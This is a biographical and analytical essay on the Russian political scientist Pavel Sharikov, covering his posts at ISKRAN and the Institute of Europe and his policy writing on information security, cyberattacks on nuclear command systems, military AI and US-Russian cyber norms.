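# Pavel Sharikov: the career and work of a Russian scholar of American politics and information security

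## Education, first posts and the study of information security, 2000 to 2015

Pavel Sharikov, who often publishes as Pasha Sharikov, is a Russian political scientist. He writes about American politics and about how governments protect computer networks and the information that passes through them. For most of his career he worked in Moscow at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISKRAN). He left in 2021, according to the Institute of Europe in Moscow, where he is now a leading researcher. Three other organizations still list him at ISKRAN: the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington; the EastWest Institute, an American think tank; and the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow.

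Georgy Arbatov founded ISKRAN in 1967 and directed it until 1995. It began as the USA Institute and later added Canada to its remit. Its researchers informed the Soviet leadership about the American economy, politics and armed forces, and helped prepare the major arms control agreements with Washington. Arbatov advised every Soviet leader from Leonid Brezhnev to Mikhail Gorbachev. Critics in the United States accused the institute of spreading disinformation there. It now bears Arbatov's name, which appears on the masthead of its monthly journal, *США & Канада* (2023) ("USA & Canada"), and it still works on arms control. At a conference in Arbatov's memory in May 2026, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *П.Р. Палажченко выступил на Арбатовских чтениях* (2026), a deputy foreign minister joined a round table at the institute on strategic stability without arms control. Strategic stability,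 a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, is central to Sharikov's later articles on nuclear weapons.

An Americanist is a scholar whose job is to follow American elections, Congress and foreign policy closely and explain them to Russian students, officials and newspaper readers. Sharikov gave his reason for doing this work in *Q & A with visiting cyber scholar Pasha Sharikov*, an autumn 2019 interview with the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), a research centre of the University of Maryland. He thinks misunderstandings about domestic politics cause much of the trouble between Russia and the United States.

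### Training and first stays in the United States

Sharikov entered the School of World Politics at the University of Humanitarian Sciences in Moscow in 2000. He graduated in 2005 with a specialist degree (Russia's older five-year first degree) in international relations. He went straight into ISKRAN's postgraduate programme, which the Institute of Europe dates from 2005 to 2008, and in 2009 defended his dissertation, titled "American cybersecurity policy" in English. He received the degree of Candidate of Sciences, Russia's first-level research degree, which English-language profiles usually call a PhD.

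In the CISSM interview he attributed the dissertation to a long-standing interest in technology policy. He was still working on the subject ten years after the defence, when he reviewed two decades of national strategies in *Evolution of American Cyber Security Policies* and argued that each presidential administration had approached cyber security differently (Sharikov, 2019). He earned a second degree, a master's in legal informatics, after studying at the law department of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow in 2011 and 2012. Legal informatics joins law to information technology.

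His first research stay in the United States was at CISSM in 2005. By his own account, he had belonged to a joint programme of CISSM and ISKRAN since 2004, when he was still studying for his first degree. In 2008 he went to George Washington University, in Washington, on a fellowship from IREX, an American organisation that funds academic exchanges. He was then in the last year of his postgraduate course and soon to defend a dissertation on US policy. The Institute of Europe lists him as a visiting research fellow for both stays, while the EastWest Institute describes them as exchange programmes. Both give only the years, so the length of the stays is unclear. He returned to CISSM for a longer visit in 2019.

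### Posts at ISKRAN and Moscow State University

The records of Sharikov's employment at ISKRAN are less consistent than those of his degrees. Four accounts, one of them his own, disagree on what rank he held and when.

| Account | Post at ISKRAN | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EastWest Institute | Research fellow | Since 2002 |
| Wilson Center | Senior research fellow | Since 2009 |
| Sharikov, interviewed by CISSM | Research fellow | Since 2009 |
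| Institute of Europe | Senior research fellow | 2011 to 2021 |

The 2002 date for Sharikov's research fellowship is hard to accept. He was about two years into a five-year first degree, and research institutes do not normally appoint undergraduates as research fellows. He may have had a junior job at ISKRAN as a student, and his place in the joint programme from 2004 shows that he had ties to the institute before he graduated. But nothing else supports a fellowship that early.

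The Institute of Europe's account is the best supported. It comes from his present employer and is the only one that gives an end date, which fits what other organisations wrote at the time. Russia Matters' *Exploring Rules of the Road in Cyber between the U.S. and Russia* (2021), a notice for a seminar on 22 June of that year, still introduced him as a senior researcher at ISKRAN. Sharikov therefore most likely became a research fellow in 2009 and a senior research fellow in 2011, and left in 2021. The Wilson Center's version would then mistakenly combine the year he started with the rank he held later. However, the Institute of Europe is the only source for the promotion in 2011. In the interview, Sharikov used "Research Fellow" for the whole decade up to 2019, which supports the start in 2009 but not the promotion.

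He also headed the Center for Applied Research, a unit within ISKRAN. None of his profiles gives the date of his appointment, and the Institute of Europe's doesn't mention the post. He held it by April 2013, when the author's note to a policy brief he wrote for CISSM listed him as head of the centre. The European Leadership Network, a London-based group that works on European security, gave him the same title when it published a commentary of his in January 2018. In July 2021 KennanX (2021), the podcast of the Kennan Institute in Washington, introduced him as "of the Center for Applied Research", without calling him its head. He probably kept the post until he left ISKRAN.

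Alongside his research, Sharikov teaches at Lomonosov Moscow State University. The Institute of Europe dates his associate professorship in political science there from 2015, and he told CISSM that he had taught several courses there on the American political system. The Russian International Affairs Council lists him as an assistant professor in the university's Faculty of World Politics, while the author's note on him in *Evolution of US Public Diplomacy*, a 2023 article in the university's own journal of world politics, has "Associate Professor". Both titles are probably translations of the Russian rank *dotsent*, and the university's version is the safer one. Sharikov also worked for ISKRAN, which is separate from the university, although a European Leadership Network blurb places it "at Moscow State University".

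The year 2015 also brought a book, *Information security in a multipolar world*.

### Information security and cybersecurity

The dissertation has "cybersecurity" in its English title and the book has "information security". Much of Sharikov's writing in English explains how the two terms differ. Cybersecurity, the usual American term, means protecting hardware, software and data against attack. Information security, the usual Russian term, covers both the content of information and the systems that carry it.

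The CISSM policy brief *Cybersecurity in Russian-U.S. Relations* (Sharikov, 2013) gave American readers an early version of this account. For Russians, Sharikov wrote, the phrase "information security" has philosophical and even spiritual overtones. He cited the Russian thinker Vladimir Vernadsky, who used the word "noosphere" for a sphere of knowledge that surrounds the Earth along with the biosphere and the geosphere. On this view, securing information means protecting a nation's knowledge and culture, and technology is only part of the job. His best evidence is Russia's official information security doctrine of 2000, which does not contain the word "internet". It treats information security as a matter of the interests of citizens, society and the state. Those interests include both the free flow of information and "social and moral stability", which could easily conflict, though Sharikov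 does not discuss this.

In *Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Sharikov (2018) used false news to illustrate the difference between the American and Russian definitions of information security. For example, an invented story about a failing bank could spread across a social network while the servers run normally, nobody breaks into an account, and every message arrives exactly as it was sent. This would not be a security breach under the American definition, because the hardware, software and data are intact, but it would be under the Russian one, because the story itself is part of what the state is supposed to protect.

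The remedies also differ. An engineer can patch a faulty server, but when a false story travels over a sound network, there is nothing to patch. The remaining option is to control which stories people see, which requires someone to decide which ones are acceptable. Sharikov is frank that in Russia the government decides. He writes that the Russian approach aims to give citizens only "proper" content, as the government defines it.

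Seven years after the policy brief, Sharikov (2020) gave a deeper explanation of the two terms in *Alternative Approaches to Information-Age Dilemmas Drive U.S. and Russian Arguments about Interference*, deriving them from two kinds of political culture. In an individualist culture such as the American one, information belongs to citizens and companies, much as other property does. The government's task is to give everyone fast and reliable access to networks, protect free speech, and keep intruders away from data and devices. In a collectivist culture such as the Russian one, the government regards information as a state asset. Security then means the government's ability to control the content of information and how people produce, spread and store it.

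Sharikov concedes in the same paper that the contrast is not this sharp. Authoritarian governments also worry about hackers and network failures. Democratic governments protect some content, such as classified files and credit card records, and ban other content, such as child pornography and some incitement to violence. He places countries along a spectrum and allows that they can move. The American reaction to the 2016 presidential election suggests that the United States did move. The theft of Democratic officials' data was a cybersecurity breach by any definition. The false messages that Russian "troll farms" posted on social media were not a breach under the narrow American definition, but he notes that Americans took both as an assault on a national institution. The distinction describes official doctrine better than it predicts what either public will tolerate.

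It has still affected diplomacy. In the 2013 brief Sharikov described Russia's repeated attempts to win support at the United Nations for a legal framework on the use of information technology, whose principles would include non-interference in domestic affairs. The United States opposed them, arguing partly that states had no shared understanding of how to behave in cyberspace, and preferred measures to build confidence and reduce risk. Russia also proposed a convention on "international information security", whose parties would refrain from using information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs. A reader who thinks in terms of cybersecurity would take this as a ban on breaking into government networks, but under the Russian definition it could also cover a foreign broadcaster or a campaign for human rights.

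There was misreading in the other direction too. Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, said in a 2010 speech on internet freedom that an attack on one nation's networks could be an attack on all. Sharikov thought this resembled Article V of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. He argued that a regional alliance was the wrong place to handle a global problem, and that NATO's programmes had pushed Russia into seeking collective measures with its own partners in Asia and the former Soviet Union. The brief is least convincing where he writes that NATO members had accused Russia of complicity in cyberattacks on their infrastructure and that later investigations "proved" Russian officials were not involved. He names no investigation and cites no source.

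In 2013 he proposed that the two countries jointly set norms to deter others from disruptive acts in cyberspace. He acknowledged that governments do not fully control information resources, so somebody will probably use a cyberweapon without permission, and that non-state groups can be better at information warfare than states. He added that without rules on military use, even measures meant to protect a country's economy could feed an arms race. He still thought the prospects were fair. Relations were better then, and officials on both sides were preparing a bilateral agreement on information security.

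By January 2018 most of that optimism had gone. In the European Leadership Network's *Understanding the Russian Approach to Information Security* (2018), Sharikov restated the contrast as a dispute about sovereignty. Western governments, he wrote, think that a sovereign country in the information age encourages global exchange through safe infrastructure. The Russian government wants "nonproliferation" (a term from nuclear arms control) of foreign information among its citizens. He gave the example of a resolution on early warning of cyberattacks that Russia blocked at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in 2012. Russian officials reportedly objected that its transparency measures threatened national sovereignty.

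The commentary's argument about net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike, is weak. Sharikov treats the rule as the basis of the Western position and takes it to mean that information is safe as long as the infrastructure is. But the rule governs how operators treat traffic and does not protect against intruders. A government could drop it, as he hints the United States had just done, without changing its view of cybersecurity.

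The commentary's criticism of Moscow is blunt for an employee of a Russian state institute. Sharikov wrote that Western political systems had proved more effective in the information era and that Russia's had failed to adapt. He found it hard to imagine that the Russian government had orchestrated every case of election interference, from the American election to the Catalan referendum. He argued that if individual Russians had taken part, this showed that the government could not control crime on its own networks. His argument leaves out the more plausible charge that the state directed only some of the operations.

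He also described a spiral in which Western media criticise Russia, the Russian government tightens its control of information at home, and the Russian part of the internet becomes more separate from the rest, which leaves the country more isolated. To break it, he suggested keeping people talking through unofficial channels such as expert groups, think tanks and educational exchanges. Diplomats call this Track 2 diplomacy, in which experts from different countries meet without official standing to discuss matters that their governments dispute. Sharikov had been taking part in exchanges between Moscow and Maryland since 2004, and in the autumn of 2019 he told CISSM that Track 2 was "urgently needed".

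## Papers on cyberattack, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, 2016 to 2019

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Much of it runs on computers, which has worried American officials for four decades. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) trace the concern to the 1983 film *WarGames*, about a teenager who accidentally hacks into the American system. The film prompted Ronald Reagan to order a review, and a presidential directive of 1984 included a warning that advances in microelectronics brought security problems as well as greater efficiency.

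Sharikov wrote three English texts on cyberattack, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons between 2016 and 2019. The background to all three is mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. This holds only while each government trusts that its order to retaliate would get through. If a government suspects that an enemy has tampered with its warning radars or launch communications, waiting to be struck first begins to look dangerous.

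### The pull towards striking first

Sharikov wrote the earliest of these papers, *Pre-emption is victory* (Austin and Sharikov, 2016), with Greg Austin, a scholar of cyber policy, for the *Nonproliferation Review*. The British Library's catalogue dates the issue 1 November 2016, but the article's digital identifier contains the year 2017, so it probably came out late. The paper starts from remarks by leading American military figures, who had discussed using cyberattacks to disable an enemy's nuclear missiles before launch.

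The Pentagon used the phrase "left of launch" for cyberattacks meant to stop missiles before they were fired. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, explains that the idea was appealing because the United States would never have enough interceptors, or enough money to build them, to stop every missile an enemy might fire, and a missile that fails on the ground does not need shooting down. In April 2016 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that such tools would reduce the burden on missile defences. Unlike an interceptor, however, a cyberattack of this kind has to be used before a launch, and it probably requires breaking into the enemy's networks well beforehand.

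According to Austin and Sharikov, Russia does not seem to have developed the idea as fully, but it sees American plans to disrupt its nuclear command and control as the main threat it faces at the strategic level of warfare. There is also Russian interest in pre-emptive attack, which converges with a view among Western strategists that cyberspace favours the attacker. Austin and Sharikov consider that view reasonable. Each side therefore has a motive to move early and can guess that the other has one too. If a Russian launch system develops a fault during a crisis, its operators may be unable to tell a worn part from the start of an American attack. If American planners expect Moscow to fire early for that reason, they have more cause to disable the missiles first. Austin and Sharikov call the result "aggravated nuclear instability".

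They thought a bilateral arms control regime for cyberspace was unlikely, because verification was difficult and relations were getting worse. They instead advised states to commit to restraint in cyberattacks on nuclear forces, and to discuss the problem in public as well as in private.

This account may overstate how much Russia fears such an attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, found Russian experts divided. Three of them, including a former general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, thought hackers probably could not reach the command systems because they were so isolated and well protected. Sergey Rogov disagreed. In November 2016 he called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces, because they could paralyse the whole command system. Rogov is the academic director of ISKRAN, where Sharikov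 then worked, so the article may reflect opinion at the institute more than a Russian consensus. Acton adds that the fear can do harm even if it is mistaken. A skilled cyberattack might leave no trace, so a government that thinks its enemy is highly skilled can suspect an attack without any evidence.

Schneider (2026) raised a more basic objection a decade later in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. She places Austin and Sharikov among the scholars who think that cyberattack opens a window for pre-emption, and complains that far too much writing on the subject rests on guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. She argues that the incentive to strike first depends on the network's structure. It is strongest when a few central hubs carry everything and are separate from conventional forces, because the effects of knocking out a hub are then large and fairly predictable.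 But command hubs are also the hardest targets, and sabotaging the weapons themselves would take years of work inside the supply chain for parts such as semiconductors.

Schneider considers corrupted data both more likely and more dangerous. Officers could stop trusting their systems' data, forces could go on alert, and someone could make a mistake. Studies of real cyber operations and war games have so far found little escalation, and people have tended to be cautious about nuclear false alarms. Schneider's argument and these findings weaken the case that cyberattack will tempt a government into deliberate pre-emption. They weaken Austin and Sharikov's advice less, because a promise to stay out of nuclear networks would also reduce the danger from corrupted data.

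The United States has moved closer to combining cyberattack with conventional strikes. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), it has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in Operation Midnight Hammer, its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attack put it under no pressure to use them before they were destroyed.

### Artificial intelligence and the four elements of a cyberthreat

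By 2018 Sharikov had added artificial intelligence to the argument. In his article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he divided a cyberthreat into four elements: source, means, target and defence. His account of AI reflects when he wrote it. He called AI "a very specific technology" and wrote that only the United States, China and Russia were reported to be developing it seriously for military use.

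Those three countries and their close allies were therefore the most likely sources of an attack. The Pentagon had just announced a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had 592 projects involving some form of AI. China was concentrating on battlefield uses such as drone swarms. Russia seemed to be behind, but Sharikov had little evidence beyond an entry in the Russian Military Encyclopedia that describes diagnostic software and decision aids in the country's missile forces.

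Sharikov's main concern about military AI was its role in decision-making. In a crisis that requires a quick decision, AI might make one that escalates the conflict, though he doesn't explain how. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes some ways this could happen even if no computer has the authority to launch. AI-enabled warfare shortens the time for human judgment. Commanders under pressure may receive a list of options that leaves out the more creative ones. They are also prone to trust a machine over their own judgment, although AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

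Sharikov mentions Dead Hand, a semi-automated Soviet system meant to let the military strike back even if an attack had killed the leadership. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested one reason a government might go further. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When an automated system would carry out the threat, the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe it, and the parliamentarians were nine points more likely to favour backing down. But the parliamentarians did not on average find the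 automated threat more believable, so it isn't clear why they were more willing to back down. If the effect is real, governments have a reason to want the automation that Sharikov feared.

Sharikov described software that could take over much of the work of human hackers. One kind would store information from reconnaissance and use it to plan an intrusion. Another would consist of many cooperating programs with no central controller for a defender to find and disable. He noted that delegates at a recent United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons had broadly agreed that humans should remain the key decision makers on the battlefield. He didn't think this was enough, since an enemy might also hack human-controlled weapons.

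Sharikov thought civilian infrastructure was especially vulnerable because private companies own most of it and governments cannot easily guarantee its security. He worried most about nuclear command and control, though in 2018 he saw no evidence that cyberweapons could attack nuclear military facilities. This was too reassuring, since Futter had reported two years earlier that a back door had been discovered in the 1990s in the naval system for broadcasting American nuclear launch orders.

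An attacker could provoke a nuclear attack without gaining control of a weapon, by feeding false signals into one country's warning system. Sharikov argues that neither Russia nor the United States would logically want this, but that a third party such as al-Qaeda might. The country that received the signals would have little time to trace them and would probably blame its main nuclear rival.

Governments sometimes blame the wrong party for a cyberattack. Acton recalls that in February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that its military networks had been hacked and assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. He is unsure whether terrorists could obtain the tools to interfere with nuclear weapons. He gives more attention to an intrusion by another nuclear state, which the victim might blame on whichever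 enemy it was confronting at the time.

Sharikov proposes putting cyber incidents and AI on the agenda of arms control talks and having the parties agree not to attack certain infrastructure. If an attack then occurred, the targeted country's leaders would have some assurance that the other government had not ordered it, and could punish the culprits proportionately.

He doubts that the threat of retaliation could do the same job. Two governments can count each other's warheads and launchers and settle on a rough balance, but there are hardly any indicators for comparing AI capabilities, and countries differ in how vulnerable they are to cyberattack. A threat also deters only if the enemy believes it, and states make a threat believable by testing or using the weapon. A nuclear test does not show a rival how to defend against the weapon, but a cyberweapon usually works through a flaw that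 the victim has not noticed. Once the victim has seen the cyberweapon in action, it can repair the flaw, and the attacker loses the advantage.

This is a good argument against deterring cyberattacks with cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that nothing else could deter them. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly kept open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems, and repairing software doesn't make that threat less credible. However, the threat makes it more dangerous to blame the wrong country for an attack.

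### The ABM Treaty as a model

If threats are a poor safeguard, governments might try an agreement instead, and Sharikov saw a model in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. He raised the idea in the *Bulletin* and emphasized it more in 2019 in the EastWest Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*, a short essay that reuses much of the earlier article.

The treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and then stop whatever missiles its victim had left, so its rival would have to build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. By leaving themselves open to retaliation, both countries removed a reason to strike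 first and a reason for an arms race. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Sharikov's comparison is stronger in one respect than he makes it. The American plans that he and Austin discussed in 2016 were part of a wider missile defence programme, and a missile that a cyberattack disables on the ground is as useless for retaliation as one that an interceptor destroys in flight. A ban on such attacks would therefore protect the ability to retaliate, as the treaty did.

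However, his summary of the treaty's principle, that the two powers accepted "mutual vulnerabilities", does not apply directly to cyberattack. In 1972 they left their territory vulnerable so that retaliation would remain certain. Leaving their command systems vulnerable to hackers would make retaliation less certain. The analogy makes sense only if each government stays out of the other's command systems while protecting its own as well as it can.

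Checking compliance is the larger difficulty. Interceptor sites are big, fixed installations with radars, so each side could count the other's interceptors from satellite photographs. As Futter points out, governments can quantify and monitor physical weapons, and cost limits how many they build, but nobody can estimate how many cyberweapons a country has or how much damage they could do. Even after a government finds malicious software in its own network, it may need a long time to work out whether the software was meant for spying or sabotage.

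Sharikov called verification "nearly impossible" in 2018, and in a 2019 essay he wrote that the two countries could hardly agree on verification provisions for AI. Yet in the same essay he asked for an agreement with ways of verification, which he described as crucial to successful talks, and he did not resolve the contradiction. He and Austin had already given the difficulty of verification as a reason not to expect such a regime.

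His interim proposals are more practical. Since relations left little room for official agreement, he suggests that experts from several countries first discuss unofficially what counts as cyber offence and defence, and how a conflict might escalate or subside. Russia, the United States and China should also consider stating publicly when they would and would not use cyberweapons. The Russian and American leaders could jointly declare that they do not intend to use cyber or AI technologies to attack each other's critical infrastructure, such as nuclear command and control.

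A declaration that nobody can check offers little protection against a disarming first strike, because a government planning one could sign the declaration and keep preparing. Acton nevertheless thinks that an agreement of this type might be enforceable, because each government would presumably scan its own nuclear networks all the time, and a would-be intruder would risk discovery and a response in kind.

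Acton's evidence is the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Three years later an American counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese cyber activity had fallen and was aimed mostly at defence contractors and technology and communications firms. Acton concludes that China had largely, though not completely, stopped hacking for commercial gain. Schwartz and Horowitz make a similar case for a treaty against automated nuclear launch, arguing that a formal public promise gives a state more to lose by cheating even if verification is impossible.

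Acton's own account reveals a weakness in enforcement by discovery. The victim of a skilled intrusion might notice nothing until a launch order failed, and identifying the intruder takes time that a crisis may not allow. Responding in kind would also mean a second intrusion into a nuclear network.

A stronger argument for the declaration is that it could help prevent unintended escalation. Nearly all the routes to such escalation that Acton describes begin with one state's cyber operation against another. Spying may look like sabotage, or malicious software may spread from a conventional network into a nuclear one. A government that means to keep its promise will tell its own agencies to stay out of nuclear networks, which leaves no operation there for the other side to misread. This benefit doesn't require inspectors, but it does require both governments to want to avoid an accidental war,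 which is a much weaker assumption than mutual trust.

Sharikov's declaration is too narrow for this purpose because it covers attacks but not espionage. A later proposal covers both. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, brought together Russian and American experts, including Sharikov, for unofficial talks in 2020 and 2021. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which resulted from these talks, recommends that both governments publicly commit not to interfere with nuclear command systems or gather digital intelligence inside them. NTI argues that they would lose little, because such intelligence would probably not be decisive. It also wants any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's deterrent to require approval from the officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons.

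NTI concedes that verification may be impossible and that third parties could still attack. The participants did not necessarily agree with every recommendation, so the text cannot be taken as Sharikov's own views.

A pledge would also have to specify which systems it protects. Some satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and Acton expects governments to find it hard to agree on which of them to cover. A detailed list might help an enemy choose its targets. A short, general pledge would avoid that problem but leave each side to interpret it.

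### Arms control and human control of nuclear weapons since 2025

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. As those months ended, the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant*, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits and that Washington had preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Schwartz and Horowitz mostly blamed Russia for the treaty's expiry.

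In September, Donald Trump called for three-way talks with Russia and China (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman replied that talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Washington and Beijing have informally agreed not to use AI to automate nuclear decisions, but Russia is not part of that understanding. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. He adds that governments have not agreed on definitions and that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to apply the principle. In November 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear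 risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

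## Maryland, expert networks and the Institute of Europe, 2019 to 2026

In autumn 2019 Sharikov returned to CISSM, where he had first stayed in 2005. He was a visiting assistant research scholar there until summer 2020, according to the University of Maryland's Global Policy Institute. CISSM and ISKRAN were long-standing partners, and he told CISSM that he had accepted the post without hesitation.

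He wanted to work out how governments could include cyber issues in a new arms control agenda, because he thought cyber threats could be as serious as nuclear weapons had been in the Cold War. He also thought a widening gap between Russian and American society made escalation more likely, and he hoped to correct some of each side's misconceptions about the other. In September 2020 CISSM published his long working paper on interference in domestic politics, and in June 2021 he contributed half of a long joint paper on rules for cyberspace.

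### Interference in domestic politics

Sharikov had long believed that Russians and Americans misread each other's domestic politics, and in the working paper he applied this view to the dispute over election interference. He argues that the two governments accuse each other of interference but mean different things by it.

Russian complaints about foreign interference are fairly recent and mostly concern money, media and civic groups. Sharikov recalls that American consultants helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996 and that Russian society seemed untroubled. USAID, the American government's aid agency, paid for election and civic projects with the knowledge and support of Russian officials. He dates the change in attitude to March 1999, when NATO decided to bomb Yugoslavia and the Russian prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, turned his plane around over the Atlantic on his way to Washington.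 Russian officials were worried about foreign-funded groups by the early 2000s, and grew more worried after the revolutions in Georgia and Ukraine and the Arab Spring. In 2012 they stopped USAID's democracy projects and introduced a law on "foreign agents". By 2018 a commission of the upper house of parliament had identified ten forms of foreign interference, including education, critical media coverage and attempts to compromise the Orthodox Church.

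Americans were complaining about the theft and publication of Democratic emails, biased coverage by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and political advertisements that Russians had bought under false names. Sharikov points out that the American indictment over the troll farms was about the stolen identities that the trolls used to get around a ban on foreign political advertising. It did not cover what the messages said, because the American government has no right to restrict political opinions, though in Russia the content itself could have been an offence.

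This explains well why the two governments misunderstand each other, but it is less convincing about the interference, because a government that sets out to disrupt a rival's election understands very well what its rival is sensitive about. Sharikov leaves open whether the Russian government set out to do this in 2016, writing that no official document has given the public hard evidence that top Russian officials authorised the information campaign.

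He is much less reserved about Russia's internal politics. He calls the system an "imitational democracy" that holds elections but keeps the opposition out of them, and says the government blames foreigners for protests instead of addressing the protesters' grievances. He describes laws that tightened control of the internet. Providers have to store data in Russia, and a 2016 law requires them to keep users' personal data for six months and share it with the intelligence agencies. A 2019 law puts nearly all telecommunications infrastructure under government control. Many people get around the restrictions, including officials who still use banned services such as LinkedIn.

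Sharikov thinks these policies also hold back the economy. Russia spent 1.1 per cent of its national income on research and development, against 2.7 per cent in the United States, and the Russian government supplied most of the money. (He puts the sums at about $40 million and almost $500 million, where he must mean billions.)

The paper also connects interference with his earlier work on nuclear weapons. The United States classed election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and a year later its nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on infrastructure. Russia's 2020 policy, as Sharikov summarises it, allowed nuclear use against an attack that threatened the country's sovereignty, and many Russian officials say that American information policy threatens it. He infers that interference, real or imagined, could trigger a military response. Taken literally,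 the documents permit this, but he does not describe how a propaganda campaign would lead a government to order a strike, and it is hard to see one doing so.

His recommendations are more careful. He wants the two sides to stop calling everything a cyberattack and to rank the acts they object to by seriousness. Spying on candidates is routine, and both countries do it. Releasing stolen or forged material to hurt a candidate is more clearly unacceptable, and changing voter records or results is worse still. An agreement need not impose identical rules on two such different political systems, as long as both sides see it as roughly fair. He adds that it could cover only what both governments consider their own responsibility, so the narrower American view of government's role would largely determine its scope. The restrictions on foreign content that Moscow wants would therefore mostly fall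 outside it.

### Rules of the road in cyberspace

*US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace*, a joint paper by Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), discusses what such an agreement might contain. Russia Matters published it on 10 June 2021 with two programmes of Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on international security. It is the jointly written item on the University of Maryland's list of Sharikov's work, since CISSM includes it among its own publications. Lauren Zabierek, who ran the Belfer Center's Cyber Project, wrote the American half with Christie Lawrence and Miles Neumann, and Sharikov wrote the Russian half alone.

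The editors gave both teams the same questions and had them work without contact. The teams still agreed on a good deal. Both thought a binding treaty impossible for now and wanted unofficial talks to continue. They also wanted each government to make clear which actions would bring retaliation, and to consider putting nuclear weapons systems off limits.

The Americans, who had interviewed 11 officials and experts, set five conditions for negotiations:

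- a costly gesture of good faith, such as Russia closing its troll farms
- an agreed timetable and list of topics
- negotiators of equal rank with real authority at home
- a shared standard of evidence for blaming an attack on someone
- a common view of what counts as proportionate retaliation

They judged that the two countries met none of these in 2021, and that signing any agreement then could even harm the United States by constraining it while Russia ignored the rules. In the long run they wanted a formal treaty with narrow prohibitions, ratified by the Senate. It might forbid tampering with ballots and election software, for example, but not "interference" in general. For both civilian and military nuclear systems, they wanted to prohibit espionage too.

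Sharikov wanted talks without preconditions, on two tracks. On the first, the two militaries would discuss only the dangers they pose to each other, as in arms control. They would begin by defining "cyber weapon" and "state-sponsored attack" and identifying the acts that would trigger military retaliation. On the second, diplomats would work on international norms and on common threats such as organised crime. He separated the tracks so that disputes over elections and propaganda would not block talks about the risk of war.

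This would require a large concession from Moscow. Russia's official position was that it did not use cyber tools offensively and that armed forces should not use them at all, so its diplomats had nothing military to discuss. Sharikov wrote that Russia could not persuade Washington, or even some of its own allies, to accept this position and would have to give it up. He asked Washington for milder language and more thought about sanctions. He argued that the sanctions of April 2021 gave Russia no reason to change its behaviour because they came with no clear conditions for lifting them. Those sanctions were partly a response to the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders had used a company's software updates to enter American government networks.

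SolarWinds exposes a gap in the two-track plan. Sharikov favours military talks partly because each government presumably controls its own armed forces, but Washington blamed SolarWinds on Russia's foreign intelligence service, which is not part of the military. The plan also depends on both governments agreeing on who carried out an attack. If they concluded that no state was behind it, they would investigate it together as a crime. In the cases that matter most, however, Washington blames the Russian state and Moscow denies it. Zabierek and colleagues note that Russia has kept denying involvement even after the United States indicted Russian intelligence officers. Sharikov suggests that private security experts could help develop a protocol for attributing attacks without exposing state secrets. This might produce better evidence, but it would not oblige either government to accept the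 result.

The two halves also differ on how dangerous the situation is. Sharikov thought a cyber incident could set off an armed conflict, for instance if one side broke into the other's weapons systems. The Americans were reluctant to call this likely because there had been no significant real example, and they worried more about malicious software getting out of control. Their example was NotPetya, a 2017 attack that Western governments attributed to Russia. It mainly targeted Ukraine but spread to more than 60 countries, did an estimated $10 billion of damage and even hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

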